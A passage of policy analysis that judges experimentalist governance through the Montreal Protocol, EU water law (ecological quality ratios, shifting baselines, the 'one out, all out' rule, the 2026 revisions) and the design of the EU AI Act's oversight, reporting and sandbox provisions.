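The Montreal Protocol has the clearest physical results of any case that advocates cite. Countries have ended nearly all production of chlorofluorocarbons, the best-known chemicals it controls, and the ozone layer has begun to recover.

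The effect of what the treaty's expert committees learned about substitutes is hard to separate from the effect of the controls themselves. Production fell because governments restricted it, and the threat of trade sanctions gave countries a reason to join. A fixed timetable with the same threat might have achieved much of the reduction. The committees probably mattered most for uses that had no obvious substitute, where a fixed timetable could have led either to shortages or to a general loosening of the rules. This is a reasonable inference from how the treaty worked, but it cannot be tested.

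Another example is an international programme to stop tuna fishing from killing dolphins. In 2011, Sabel and Zeitlin traced its origin to a dispute over an American law that protected marine mammals. A ruling under the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, the main world trade treaty at the time, went against the law, and the countries involved developed a joint programme through the Inter-American Tropical Tuna Commission. The programme has a clear measure of success because dolphin deaths can be counted. But fleets that wanted to sell tuna in the United States also had a commercial reason to protect dolphins, so a fall in deaths would not show how much came from learning.

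In *New Modes of Pluralist Global Governance*, De Burca, Keohane and Sabel (2013) used both cases to illustrate experimentalist governance, but wrote that for some of these regimes it might be too early to tell whether they were dealing adequately with the problem.

### The critics' case

In 2012 the journal *Regulation & Governance* published a symposium on Sabel and Zeitlin's edited book about EU experimentalism. *Experimentalist governance* (Eckert and Börzel, 2012) introduced the symposium. The contributors questioned whether the theory described the EU accurately and whether the method was as desirable as its advocates believed.

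Börzel asked how common experimentalism was compared with other forms of governance, and what effect it had on policy. Both questions are hard to answer when the theory's definition is so flexible, especially since its founders chose most of the early cases. Sabel and Zeitlin answer that the pattern appears in many fields, but one of those fields is workplace safety, where the network existed but the learning was poor.

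Experimentalism is better treated as a matter of degree. *Balancing experimentalist and hierarchical governance in European Union electricity and telecommunications regulation* (Mathieu and Rangoni, 2019) takes this approach and finds that experimentalism coexists with traditional hierarchy. In telecommunications, for instance, national regulators have had to show certain draft decisions to their peers and consider their comments, and the Commission has been able to make a regulator withdraw a draft. Such mixtures are common, and pure experimentalism may well be rare.

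Because these cases mix experimentalism with hierarchy, critics can object that hierarchy produces the results. Electricity supports this objection, since the tariff agreement needed legislation and each major step on auctions ended in a binding rule. Sabel and Zeitlin reply that a penalty default forces people to look for a solution without specifying it. This fits the tariff dispute, where legislators adopted what the Forum had already agreed, and it fits the auctions even better. But the method then depends on someone being able to make law. Without the Commission and the legislators, the Forum could have got no further than an agreement in principle.

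The method may also give too much power to experts. The people who met in Florence were mostly officials, company representatives and specialists, and voters could remove few of them. Fossum argued in *Reflections on experimentalist governance* (2012) that judging what the method contributes to democracy requires a more systematic look at representation. Sabel and Zeitlin replied that representative democracy "cannot simply be extended but needs to be reconceived" (quoted in *Extending Experimentalist Governance*). They had also argued that experts who have to answer each other's criticism in public can no longer present their opinion as beyond dispute.

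That argument depends on the criticism being public. Outside observers of the medicines agency complained that very little information about its assessments was available. Seven members of one of its expert committees wrote to the European Parliament asking that the agency publish minority opinions, so that people could see when the experts disagreed. Their letter suggests that peer review can work well inside an agency while giving outsiders little information they can use.

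Unequal power is the most serious objection, because it can distort learning. Powerful participants may decide which options others try, what others measure and which results count as a success. De Burca and colleagues described such a case, which Rangoni and Zeitlin also cite, in a poverty-reduction programme of the international financial institutions. The programme had the formal structure of experimentalist governance. But its central officials were convinced they already knew how to reduce poverty, and finance ministers who agreed with them dominated the work in each country. Other groups had no effective way to challenge this consensus. Local bodies knew the central officials were not interested in their views, so they took part only as a formality.

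In Sabel and Zeitlin's theory, uncertainty gives powerful participants more reason to explore alternatives, because they cannot easily calculate which solution serves them. The theory also requires that no single participant can impose a solution. The Florence Forum supports the first claim to some extent, since Germany accepted auctions that threatened its established companies. But powerful participants still limited the options there. A single European electricity exchange would have made implicit auctions much easier, and the national exchanges strongly opposed it because it threatened their existence. The regional trials therefore tested ways of coordinating several exchanges, and may have found the best solution among those that the exchanges would tolerate.

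Requiring that power be dispersed does not fully answer the objection, because the method can still fail where power is concentrated. But weaker groups can sometimes gain influence even there. Quack (2013) studied international accounting and copyright rules in *Regime complexity and expertise in transnational governance*. Small groups of powerful participants had dominated both fields for more than three decades. Public authorities gained influence over accounting standards by bringing in other kinds of knowledge and demanding more oversight. In copyright, loose coalitions of campaigners moved from negotiations between governments to private rule-making, where their ideas matched what many ordinary people were already doing. In both fields, the weaker side needed its own expertise and a setting where it could use it.

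### When it succeeded

The electricity regulators succeeded under favourable conditions. They disagreed about methods, but most accepted that power should move across borders, and no country could trade without its neighbours. Several regions tried different methods at the same time, and the Forum and the regulators' network were responsible for comparing them. If talks failed, the Commission could propose a law or threaten a competition case. The Montreal Protocol had similar advantages, including agreement on the basic danger, expert committees to compare solutions and a credible threat of trade sanctions.

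Workplace safety regulation lacked participants who needed each other, and the poverty programme lacked a central body that wanted to learn. The bidding-zone reviews had both to some extent, but made little progress when those likely to be worse off after a change could see what they would lose.

The successful cases also had measures that were hard to dispute. Countries could count the tonnes of a chemical that their factories produced. When the link between Germany and Denmark went wrong, regulators could quickly see the problem in the prices and flows and abandon the method before the rest of Europe adopted it.

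## What does EU water law show about slow, cumulative damage?

The Water Framework Directive, adopted in 2000, is the EU's main law for protecting rivers, lakes, coastal waters and groundwater. It is probably also the closest precedent in EU law for governing a slow decline with many small causes. A river might lose most of its fish over thirty years because of fertiliser from hundreds of farms, a few dams, and mercury that settles out of the air. No single farm or dam accounts for the loss, and every owner may have a permit. Unlike the failure of the German–Danish electricity link, this damage may become clear only when someone compares the river with what it used to be.

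### A goal that officials define as they go

The directive replaced seven detailed laws from the 1970s on subjects such as dangerous substances and water for fish. It set one broad goal, "good water status", which member states had to reach by 2015, or by 2027 if they could justify a delay. They also had to prevent their waters from deteriorating. For surface water, good status has an ecological part, mainly about plants, animals and habitats, and a chemical part, about a common list of pollutants. Sabel and Zeitlin pointed out that the legislators deliberately left the goal's meaning open and expected officials to work out how to assess it during implementation.

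National authorities pursue the goal through plans that last about six years. The first plans covered 2009 to 2015, the second 2016 to 2021, and the third 2022 to 2027. Each plan covers a river basin district, whose boundaries follow the water rather than town or provincial borders. This avoids part of the difficulty that Pasadena had with smog. A plan describes the pressures on the district's waters, reports their condition and sets out measures to improve them. The Commission then assesses the plans, publishes a report and makes recommendations to each country.

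With so open a goal, countries could easily have defined good water in incompatible ways. In May 2001 the national officials in charge of water policy, known as the water directors, agreed with the Commission on a Common Implementation Strategy. The directive had not provided for this arrangement, which is informal and has three levels:

- Working groups of specialists compare existing national practices and write guidance, for example on which indicators to use.
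- A Strategic Coordination Group of member-state representatives, with the Commission in the chair, reviews this work and advises the water directors.
- The water directors meet twice a year and steer the whole process.

The strategy has produced 38 guidance documents, according to the European Commission's *EU Overview* (2025). They are not binding in themselves, but the Commission and a committee of member states can make guidance binding, as they did with the guidance on national reporting. The participants treat the guidance as "living documents" that they will update. They also reviewed their own organisation every two years and changed it when questions did not fit within any one working group.

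Sabel and Zeitlin presented the directive as regulation designed to revise itself. They wrote in 2007, two years before the first plans began, so they could describe how officials had organised the work but not what happened to the water.

### Measuring a river against an undisturbed one

To assess a river's ecology, officials first need to know what a healthy river of that kind looks like. A cold mountain stream naturally contains different species from a wide lowland river, so officials sort waters into types and set a reference condition for each. The European Commission's 2025 report on the third round of plans defines this as the conditions that prevail with no human disturbance, or almost none. The reference condition is fixed, so officials can measure later decline against it. Biologists can describe it from the least disturbed sites that remain or, where there are none, from models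 or historical records.

They then sample the river and divide the observed value by the reference value. The result is the ecological quality ratio. Suppose that undisturbed streams of one type contain 40 species of insect larvae, snails and other small animals, and that a sample from one stream contains 26:

ecological quality ratio = observed value ÷ reference value = 26 ÷ 40 = 0.65

A ratio close to 1 means the stream is almost undisturbed, and a ratio close to 0 means little of its natural life is left. Officials use the ratio to put the stream into one of five classes: high, good, moderate, poor or bad. They do the same for other elements, such as fish and water plants.

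Whether 0.65 counts as good depends on where a country sets the boundary between good and moderate. A country with a boundary of 0.60 would call this stream good, while a neighbour with a boundary of 0.70 would call it moderate and have to pay for repairs. In a process called intercalibration, countries that share a type of river compare how their methods classify similar sites, then adjust their boundaries until "good" describes roughly the same degree of damage. Each country can keep its own sampling method as long as its results are comparable.

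The European Commission reported "huge progress" through intercalibration but found that national results are still hard to compare. For instance, countries choose which additional pollutants to monitor in a particular river basin, and some monitor many more than others. A country that monitors more pollutants has more chances to find one above its limit.

### When the baseline moves

The ratio measures decline reliably only if the reference stays where it is. Suppose that officials estimate the reference afresh in each planning cycle by visiting the region's best remaining streams. These streams are also losing 5% of their species per cycle, perhaps because of pollution from the air. If the ordinary stream declines at the same rate, the results look like this (the species counts are averages over several samples):

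| Planning cycle | Species at the reference sites | Species in the ordinary stream | Ratio if officials re-estimate the reference | Ratio if the reference stays at 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40.0 | 26.0 | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| 2 | 38.0 | 24.7 | 0.65 | 0.62 |
| 3 | 36.1 | 23.5 | 0.65 | 0.59 |
| 4 | 34.3 | 22.3 | 0.65 | 0.56 |

By the fourth cycle, 18 years after the first, the stream has lost 14% of its species, but its official ratio has not changed. With a fixed reference and a boundary of 0.60, it would have dropped out of the good class in the third cycle. Ecologists call this problem a shifting baseline. It can arise without any cheating, even when a biologist carefully records what lives in the best stream in the region. More frequent visits would not help, because the error comes from comparing the stream with a reference that has also declined.

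A fixed reference can also make a local authority appear to be failing because of changes it cannot control. If the climate warms, some cold-water species will disappear from even the most carefully protected stream. Officials may then have a good reason to change the reference. They can keep the old one as well and publish both ratios, so that readers can see how much of any change in the result comes from the stream and how much from the revision.

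### The worst element decides

Once officials have classified each element, the directive's "one out, all out" rule gives the whole water body the class of its worst element. A river with healthy plants and clean water but hardly any fish therefore cannot be classed as good. The rule is sensible because an average would allow a good score for plants to hide the loss of the fish.

The rule also makes a river more likely to be wrongly classed as failing when more elements are tested. Suppose a river is good in all four elements tested, but each test has a 10% chance of wrongly finding a failure. If the errors are independent, the chance that all four tests are right is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 66%, so the river has a 34% chance of ending up in the wrong class. If the authority tests six elements with the same error rate, that chance rises to 47%, even though the river's condition is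 no worse.

Errors in the other direction are much rarer. Suppose a river truly fails in one of the four elements, and each test also has a 10% chance of missing a failure. The river passes by mistake only if the test for that element is wrong and the other three are right, which has a probability of 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 7%. The rule produces many false alarms but misses few damaged rivers. That trade-off may be reasonable for protecting water, but it makes the share of good rivers a poor measure of change.

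The overall classification also hides partial recovery. A river that used to fail in three elements and now fails in one is still classed below good. The European Commission reported that plankton, bottom-living plants and invertebrates had improved in lakes, and that invertebrates had improved in rivers, but that the overall classification tended to conceal these gains. It can also hide decline, if a river that already fails in one element begins to fail in others without falling into a lower class.

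### Did the water get better?

The European Environment Agency, an EU body that compiles environmental data, found that 39.6% of surface waters had good or high ecological status in 2021. This was 0.9 percentage points lower than in the previous cycle, when the share was 40.5% for the same countries. The published figure for that cycle was 42.4%, but it included Finland and Hungary, which are missing from the 2021 data. Their absence accounts for about two thirds of the 2.8-point difference between the published figures. Including Norway, which is outside the EU, would raise the 2021 figure to 47%.

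The European Commission made its own comparison for 20 member states. Some had not submitted usable electronic data, so it had to read their plans as documents. It found that 39.5% of surface waters were in good status, compared with 39.1% for the same countries a cycle earlier, and described the result as "about the same", whereas the agency described a continuing decline. Each compared the same set of countries across cycles, but the changes were so small that the choice of countries determined whether waters appeared to improve or decline. The safest reading is that about 60% of surface waters were not in good status six years after the original deadline, and that this share had hardly changed.

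Even comparing the same countries over time can mislead, because some had redrawn the boundaries of their water bodies, while others had started to monitor waters whose condition had been unknown or had adopted stricter limits. Poland reported a 22.9% reduction in waters with good ecological status, and Lithuania a 15.5% reduction. The Commission thought that better knowledge might explain much of this. It may be right, but it is hard to tell how much of such a fall is real, because a true decline could look like the result of better monitoring.

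Chemical status shows the problem more clearly. The share of surface waters in good chemical status fell from 33.5% in 2015 to 26.8% in 2021. Most failures came from a few persistent substances found almost everywhere, including mercury, which comes partly from burning fossil fuels, and flame retardants from products such as furniture foam. Without these substances, 81% of surface waters would have passed, about the same as in the previous cycle. More monitoring and stricter limits seem to explain much of the fall. Lithuania reported the largest drop, 98.7%, but the chemical status of 94.6% of its surface waters was now unknown. Many of them had probably been reclassified from "good" to "unknown" without any change in the water.

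The groundwater results looked better, but they also deserve some suspicion. Countries reported that 95% of their groundwater bodies had enough water, up from 92.4%. Yet water scarcity was increasing, and groundwater's share of all water extracted had risen from 19% in 2000 to 23% in 2019. The Commission warned that measuring groundwater levels was not enough, and wanted countries to rely less on historical trends and to consider the wetlands and rivers that groundwater feeds. An indicator can stay good for years because it leaves out the part of the system where damage appears first.

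### Late plans and missing data

Countries had to adopt their third plans by March 2022. Seven countries, including Ireland, Greece and Portugal, had not submitted theirs by September 2023, when the European Commission stopped accepting material for its report. By then the Commission had begun legal proceedings against the late countries. The report appeared in February 2025 and used monitoring data from 2016 to 2021, so its oldest observations were about nine years old. A delay that long would be far more serious for a technology that changes as quickly as AI.

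Some of the data that did arrive had large gaps. More than twenty years after the directive took effect, Denmark, Estonia and Lithuania still did not know the chemical status of most of their surface waters. Countries monitored different things at different intervals. Very often they relied on expert judgement, or assumed that a water body resembled others under similar pressure, instead of sampling it. This saves money and may be accurate enough for a general estimate, but it is a poor way to detect that one river has begun to differ from the rest.

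Most countries consulted farmers, water companies, campaign groups and the public, but many plans did not explain what the authorities had done with the comments. An outsider therefore could not tell whether a local warning had changed anything. The omission matters because dynamic accountability depends on authorities giving reasons for their choices.

### Why knowing about the damage did not repair it

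The directive has been much better at finding damage than at reversing it. The Commission credits it with improving knowledge of Europe's waters, and countries can now name the main causes of failure. Pollution that settles from the air affects 59% of surface waters, physical changes such as dams and drainage affect 57%, and farm pollution affects 32%. Many waters have several of these problems. Only 13% of waters are harmed by human activities that nobody has identified.

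Water authorities often cannot act on what they know, because many causes of damage lie outside their powers. Their river basin districts follow the boundaries of the water, not the reach of these causes. They can refuse a permit to a factory that discharges waste through a pipe, and the European Commission notes relative success with this kind of pollution. They have much less control over the fuels that power stations burn, the subsidies that farmers receive or the demand for hydropower. Other ministries decide these matters and have other goals.

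Countries failed to carry out a considerable number of the measures in their second plans. They named lack of money as the most common obstacle, followed by unexpected delays and missing national rules. In their third plans, they often listed many measures without estimating how far these would go towards bringing their waters to good status. The Commission had already recommended that countries work out how much fertiliser and pesticide pollution they needed to cut, but few had done so by the next cycle. In this case the reporting and recommendations worked as intended, but most countries did not change course.

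The directive also seems to lack an effective penalty default. Most member states said they did not expect to reach good ecological status in all their waters by 2027. Some of the delay is unavoidable, since fish take time to return after a river gets cleaner and old pollution can stay in the mud for decades. But governments that feared the consequences of missing the deadline would have had a stronger reason to find the money and confront other ministries earlier. The Commission can take countries to court, but it can more easily prove that a plan is late than that a country did too little about thousands of small causes of damage.

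In November 2025 the Commission began a "structured dialogue" with member states on applying the water rules better. In October 2026 Belgium's three regions signed a statement with the EU's environment commissioner that includes commitments to review water and discharge permits and to remove barriers from shared rivers. Belgium was only the second country to complete the process, according to The Brussels Times' *EU pushes Belgium to tackle PFAS, floods, and farm pollution*. The dialogue makes it more likely that somebody will respond to the findings, but the priorities in the statement still have to be acted on before rivers get cleaner.

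The directive's regular cycle of monitoring and reporting did not produce the recovery that legislators had promised for 2015. The directive may still have helped. Without it, pressure on water from farming, building and a warmer climate might have caused a steep decline, and the improvement in particular groups of plants and animals suggests that some measures worked. This is hard to confirm because there is no comparable Europe without the directive.

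### Revising the directive in 2026

The law requires the Commission to review the list of surface-water pollutants every six years and update it if necessary, and a similar rule covers groundwater. Yet before the latest revision, the lists had last changed in 2013 and 2014, as the European Environmental Bureau, a network of environmental campaign groups, points out in *EU Council adopts improved water quality standards* (2026). The Commission proposed new lists in 2022, and the revised law took effect on 11 May 2026.

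It adds pesticides, medicines and several PFAS, the long-lasting industrial chemicals known as "forever chemicals". The rules also address microplastics for the first time. WAM (2026), the Emirates news agency, reported that authorities must warn those downstream after a pollution incident. Governments have until 22 December 2027 to write the changes into national law, but according to the European Environmental Bureau they don't have to meet the new standards until 2039. So the cycle brought new scientific knowledge into the rules, but this took 13 years for surface water, and the new standards may take another 13 to apply in full.

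The same revision loosened the ban on deterioration. Subject to safeguards, it permits works that harm water only temporarily, such as rebuilding a bridge, and activities that move existing pollution without adding to it, such as dredging. The Commission presents this as flexibility for important economic activities. The European Environmental Bureau objects that the exemptions weaken the directive's central principle. Each activity might do little harm on its own, but the harm from many small exemptions could add up, and an authority that considers each application separately may not notice. Whether the safeguards prevent this will depend partly on whether anyone tracks the combined harm.

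A second revision has been more controversial. In December 2025 the Commission announced that it would review the directive and make targeted changes as part of RESourceEU, its plan to secure supplies of critical raw materials. The aim was to protect industry from geopolitical and price shocks, according to the Commission's *Water Framework Directive* page. Mining and metals companies had complained that the directive's safeguards delayed permits for new mines. From 17 March to 14 April 2026, more than three months after announcing the revision, the Commission asked for evidence about "regulatory bottlenecks".

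Five environmental organisations complained to the European Ombudsman in September 2026. In the European Environmental Bureau's *Commission failed to gather relevant evidence before announcing overhaul* (2026), they argued that the Commission had made a political decision first and looked for reasons afterwards. They noted that a full review in 2019 had found the directive fit for purpose. They also said the Commission's own guidance for the mining sector, published in May 2026, had concluded that existing law already allowed ample flexibility. Two Swedish mining companies whose projects had been cited as blocked had since received permits.

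The Commission replied that it was holding a "transparent and inclusive dialogue" and was still assessing the responses, Reuters reported in *EU faces complaint over plan to simplify more environmental laws*. The Ombudsman can investigate and make recommendations but cannot force the Commission to change its plan.

The Commission's own dates support the complaint about the order of events. The claim that the directive does not obstruct mining is harder to judge, because a company that eventually receives a permit may have lost years waiting for it. Both sides also have an interest in the outcome. As of early November 2026, the Commission does not appear to have published a formal proposal to revise the directive. In its 2027 work programme, it promises a European Water Initiative that could include a legislative proposal, according to the European Environmental Bureau's *EU Commission threatens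 nature laws despite heavy opposition* (2026).

An older EU law on environmental impact assessment shows how revision is supposed to work. The Commission had to report every five years on how countries applied the law, and it recognised that developers often failed to consider alternatives to their projects. According to Sabel and Zeitlin, legislators then required developers to describe the main alternatives they had studied and give reasons for their choice. The planned water revision did not begin with a finding of this kind about water. Elected governments may legitimately decide that metals matter more than some rivers, but the cycle of reporting and review gives little protection against such a decision about priorities, and making a law easy to revise also makes it easier to weaken.

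### What would carry over to social institutions

Several techniques for measuring water would work elsewhere. An authority can choose a starting date, record the situation in detail and keep the raw data, so that its successors cannot unknowingly replace the baseline. It can publish the result for each element as well as an overall grade. When it changes a method, it can use both the old and new methods for one cycle to see how much of any change in the results came from the method. When it compares two cycles, it can include only the places that reported in both.

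Intercalibration could also be applied to AI oversight. The four cities in the earlier example, which use AI to prepare welfare decisions, could give their officials the same fifty files and check whether "an official was able to change the result" means the same thing in each city.

The cities' other test shows how easily a social baseline can shift. The cities compare the AI's proposals with the decisions officials make without seeing them. After several years of working with the software, officials may begin to make decisions that resemble its proposals, or new officials may never learn to judge a case alone. The proposals and the officials' decisions would then become more alike, and the cities might conclude that the software had improved. To detect the change, they would need decisions made before the software was introduced, and even these would become less useful as welfare law changed.

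Social institutions have no undisturbed state. A biologist can say what a stream would contain without people, but a welfare office or a parliament cannot exist without them. Any baseline must therefore come from a particular date, and people will disagree about which one. Many people had less influence over their governments in 1950 than they have today, so few would accept that year as a model. A dated baseline can show how much an institution has changed, but people still have to decide whether the change is a loss. Agreeing on a baseline for human influence over institutions would be harder than any problem water officials have faced.

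Reference sites for AI would also be hard to keep. Just as some remote streams escape most pollution, a few offices in a country may adopt AI later than the rest. Those offices could serve as a comparison for a while, but there would tend to be fewer of them as AI spread, and they may have been unusual from the start.

A loss of human influence might be even harder to repair. People who want a declining river restored can still vote, campaign and go to court, and even that has not been enough to restore most of Europe's rivers. A loss of human influence would weaken those means too. An authority that detected such a loss would also need power over its causes, and water authorities mostly lack that kind of power over the causes of river damage.

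## Does the EU AI Act create an experimentalist network?

The AI Act regulates uses of AI according to the risk they pose. It bans nine practices, such as social scoring, and sets detailed duties for "high-risk" uses. The European Commission's *AI Act* page gives software that sorts job applications or scores exams as examples of high-risk uses. The provider, the company that develops a high-risk system, must meet requirements including data quality, documentation and human oversight. The deployer, an organisation that uses the system, has fewer duties. A separate part of the Act covers general-purpose AI models.

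A second law, the Digital Omnibus, amended the Act in July 2026. The Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces the official text. The amendment postponed the high-risk duties until 2 December 2027 for the uses that the Act lists, and until 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Authorities therefore have almost no experience of enforcing the largest part of the Act, so any assessment has to rely mainly on the Act's design.

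### The institutions

- **National market surveillance authorities** check AI systems on the market. They can investigate a system, order corrections or have it withdrawn (Articles 70, 74 and 79).
- **The AI Office**, which is part of the Commission, enforces the rules for general-purpose models. Since the Omnibus it has also been the only authority for most AI systems whose provider built the underlying model, and for AI in the largest online platforms and search engines (Article 75).
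- **The AI Board** has one representative from each member state. It advises the Commission and helps national authorities coordinate (Articles 65 and 66).
- **The Scientific Panel** consists of 60 independent experts who serve two-year terms, according to The Brussels Times' *EU launches expert bodies to guide AI Act enforcement*. It can send the AI Office a "qualified alert", a reasoned warning that a general-purpose model may pose a concrete risk at EU level (Article 90). The Commission may then investigate, but does not have to.
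- **The Advisory Forum** gives opinions on request (Article 67). Lupa.cz's *Česko bude mít hlas v poradním orgánu Unie k AI Actu* reports that the Commission chose 174 experts and organisations from over 700 applicants. They include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google as well as universities and campaign groups.
- **European standards bodies**, mainly CEN and CENELEC, turn the requirements for high-risk systems into technical standards (Article 40). The law presumes that a provider that follows an approved standard meets the requirements it covers.
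- **Regulatory sandboxes** are programmes in which companies test AI systems under an authority's supervision before selling them (Article 57).

### Two readings of the Act

Some EU officials hoped that the Act would become a world standard, as the EU's data-protection law largely did. Scholars call this spread of EU rules the "Brussels effect". Companies adopt the rules everywhere because they want to sell in the EU's large market, and other governments copy the rules. Crum (2025) argued in *Brussels effect or experimentalism?* that experimentalist governance better describes the Act's likely influence.

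Crum thought few of the Act's rules were specific enough to copy. Apart from the bans, a registration system and some transparency duties, most provisions set up procedures and leave their content to be decided later. A company that broke the rules would usually have a chance to respond and correct the problem before it faced a fine. National authorities supervise most high-risk systems, while the Commission supervises general-purpose models, and Crum thought one of these two strategies might eventually dominate. He called the Act more of "a laboratory of collective learning" than a basis for heavy-handed intervention.

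His conclusion mainly concerns relations between jurisdictions. He treats the EU, the United States and China as the local units, which learn by watching one another's rules and copying what works. He found a possible framework goal in the concerns shared across international declarations, such as the February 2025 Paris AI summit declaration, which the United States and Britain declined to sign. He wrote much less about whether authorities inside the EU have to question one another's results.

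Crum's evidence about the Act's contents also does not show a learning cycle. A law can leave its details open without giving anyone a way to find out what they should be. Two strategies used side by side are an experiment only if someone compares their results. Crum accepted that legislators may not have combined the Act's two strategies on purpose.

Other scholars see the Act mainly as product-safety law. Ahern (2025), in *Operationalising AI Regulatory Sandboxes under the EU AI Act*, explained that it uses the EU's existing method for regulating products, with an added concern for fundamental rights. For most of the listed uses, the provider assesses its own system, usually against technical standards, then signs a declaration of compliance and attaches a CE mark (Articles 43, 47 and 48). These systems do not need prior approval from a public authority, unlike innovative medicines, which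 the Commission approves.

This procedure establishes whether a product meets a standard, whereas an experimentalist review would also assess whether the standard serves its purpose. Crum reported a related criticism by Almada and Radu, who thought the product-safety model compromised the Act's aim of protecting fundamental rights. He also cited Almada and Petit's point that the Act treats risk narrowly, mainly as malfunction and to some extent as misuse. But welfare software can work as its designers intended and still leave officials with no decisions to make.

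The product-safety reading accurately describes most of the Act's provisions. The Act could still create an experimentalist network, because regulators also learn under product-safety law, through incident reports, recalls and revised standards. These methods work best when a faulty product causes visible harm. The Act's requirements at each step of the cycle determine whether regulators can also learn about less visible problems.

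### Who decides what the goal means?

Article 1 sets the aims of promoting "human-centric and trustworthy" AI, protecting health, safety and fundamental rights, and supporting innovation. These aims are as open-ended as "good water status". Articles 8 to 15 make them somewhat more specific for high-risk systems. Article 14, for example, requires providers to design these systems so that people can effectively oversee them during use.

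In water policy, national officials and the Commission worked out in their own working groups what the goal meant. Under the AI Act, this task falls largely to committees at CEN and CENELEC. The Commission had not yet approved the standards needed to apply the Act when *The Bathtub of European AI Governance* (Deckenbrunnen, Buscemi and colleagues, 2026) examined the Act's provisions for learning from experience. If the committees fail to deliver suitable standards, the Commission can write common specifications (Article 41). That power could act as a mild penalty default for companies that would rather influence the standards from inside a committee.

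Once a standard exists, providers have a fairly fixed target. A member state that finds a standard inadequate can file an objection with the Commission under the EU's general law on standards, and the Commission can withdraw the standard's legal effect. Local experience can therefore affect the standards, but only if a government objects.

### How much freedom do national authorities have?

National authorities choose which systems to inspect and how to organise their work. Member states set their own penalties within limits (Article 99), but they generally can't add their own requirements, because the Act is meant to let a compliant system be sold throughout the EU. For example, one country could not require exam-scoring software to meet a stricter test of human oversight to see whether it helped.

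Employment is an important exception, because Article 2(11) allows member states to protect workers more strongly when employers use AI. One country could give staff the right to have a manager review an automated decision, and another could give works councils a veto over new software. Regulators could learn a good deal from these differences about keeping people involved in decisions, but the Act does not require anyone to report on them.

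The Omnibus further reduced national authorities' freedom by giving the AI Office sole responsibility for many systems that companies build on their own models. A national authority that suspects one of these systems of breaking the rules can ask the AI Office to investigate. The AI Office must reply within four months, either saying it will use its powers or giving reasons for not doing so. This duty to give reasons is a small example of dynamic accountability, in which the centre answers to a local body, although the local body can no longer try its own solution.

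### Who reports what to whom?

A provider must report serious incidents involving its high-risk systems to the market surveillance authority of the country where they happened, normally within 15 days (Article 73). Serious incidents include deaths, serious harm to health, serious disruption of critical infrastructure and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. The national authority must then notify the Commission.

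Providers of high-risk systems supervised by the AI Office report to the AI Office instead. The AI Office must pass the information to the authority in the country where the provider or its legal representative is based (Article 75(1a)). If a hiring system harms applicants in Portugal and its provider's legal representative is in Ireland, the AI Office must inform the Irish market surveillance authority. Article 75(1a) does not require it to inform the Portuguese authority, which could therefore be the last to learn about the harm.

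The start date for reporting is also somewhat uncertain. Digital Policy Alert, which tracks digital legislation, lists the duty as applying from 2 August 2026 to AI in certain regulated products. But the rules that classify those systems as high-risk apply only from August 2028, so it is unclear how many reports the duty will produce before then.

Incident reports would probably not reveal the problem in City A, the hypothetical city whose officials spend 40 seconds on each welfare case. Its software would be high-risk under the Act because it helps decide who receives public benefits. The provider could show that officials can reject the software's proposals, and the city could assign trained people to review them. Nothing would break down on any particular day, and the city would have no general duty to report that officials changed only 1% of proposals.

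The fundamental rights impact assessment (Article 27) comes closer. Public bodies and some private deployers must complete one before they first use certain high-risk systems. In it, they must describe their arrangements for human oversight, and they must send the results to the market surveillance authority. Uuk (2026) reported in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that in November 2026 the Commission was seeking comments on a draft of the template that deployers will have to use.

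An authority could compare cities far more easily if they all answered the same questions. But the assessment describes what a deployer plans to do, and the deployer has to update it only if relevant elements change. City A could truthfully write that an official reviews every proposal, and the authority would still need figures from normal use, such as the time spent on each case, to find out how thorough those reviews were.

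### Sandboxes as places to learn

Britain's financial regulator opened the first regulatory sandbox in 2016, drawing on clinical trials as a model. By 2024 Ahern knew of financial sandboxes in about 70% of EU member states. Under the AI Act, every member state must have at least one AI sandbox running by 2 August 2027, alone or jointly with other member states. The Omnibus extended the original deadline by a year and allowed the AI Office to open an EU-level sandbox for systems it supervises.

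The reporting duty for sandboxes is the most experimentalist provision in the Act. National authorities must send the AI Office and the Board a yearly report on results, incidents and lessons learned (Article 57(16)). Where relevant, the report should include recommendations on revising the Act. Authorities must publish the reports or summaries of them, and the Commission must take the reports into account "where appropriate".

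How much regulators will learn depends first on whether they have enough staff and whether companies take part. Ahern noted that the same national authorities have to encourage innovation, explain the Act and enforce it. Financial sandboxes took a lot of staff time to help relatively few companies. There is some evidence that investment in financial technology rose after countries introduced sandboxes, but there is little research on whether the sandboxes achieved their aims. Policymakers have reported mixed effects on competition.

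Participation is voluntary, and AI companies may also see little reason to join. An AI sandbox cannot relax the legal requirements, and completing it does not create a legal presumption that a system complies. Participants may worry about revealing confidential information. According to Deckenbrunnen and colleagues, companies also fear that a sandbox will not protect them from penalties under other laws, such as medical device law. The companies that join may be unrepresentative, particularly if those with the most worrying systems stay away.

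Ahern's main concern was coordination. If national sandboxes interpret the Act differently, companies can look for the most lenient one, which she called "sandbox arbitrage". She wanted the Commission and the Board to set common rules, and Article 58 requires the Commission to adopt detailed arrangements. An experimentalist would want to keep some of the variation so that authorities could learn from it, but unless they have to explain their differences to one another, arbitrage is more likely than learning.

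Deckenbrunnen and colleagues studied the technical side of the same problem. They mapped how evidence should pass from companies, through national and EU bodies, to the Commission, and found no clearly defined technical basis for doing this at scale. They proposed shared testing environments to measure properties such as accuracy, robustness and bias consistently. These would serve roughly the same purpose for software as intercalibration does for rivers, and could be used in sandboxes, in companies' own assessments and by outside certifiers.

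Better tests would make the results of different sandboxes easier to compare, but they would mostly measure the system rather than the office that uses it. A sandbox also covers a limited period before the system goes on sale. City A's officials might spend seven minutes on each case during a supervised trial and 40 seconds two years later, after the sandbox had closed.

### Does anyone compare national results?

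The AI Board is the natural place for peer review. Its tasks include sharing expertise and good practice, helping national authorities work consistently, and hearing about their experience of enforcement (Article 66). But the Act does not require member states to explain to each other why their results differ.

Article 79 creates a narrower form of peer scrutiny. A national authority that restricts a non-compliant system must inform the other member states and the Commission, which normally have three months to object. If one of them objects, the Commission decides whether the measure was justified (Article 81). An authority may therefore have to defend a restriction, but this procedure does not cover a failure to act.

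The Omnibus also introduced something close to an experimentalist arrangement for AI literacy, the ability to use AI knowledgeably. Companies choose how to support it among their staff, and the Board must recommend common objectives (Article 4). But the article does not require anyone to report the results, so the Board may have little to compare.

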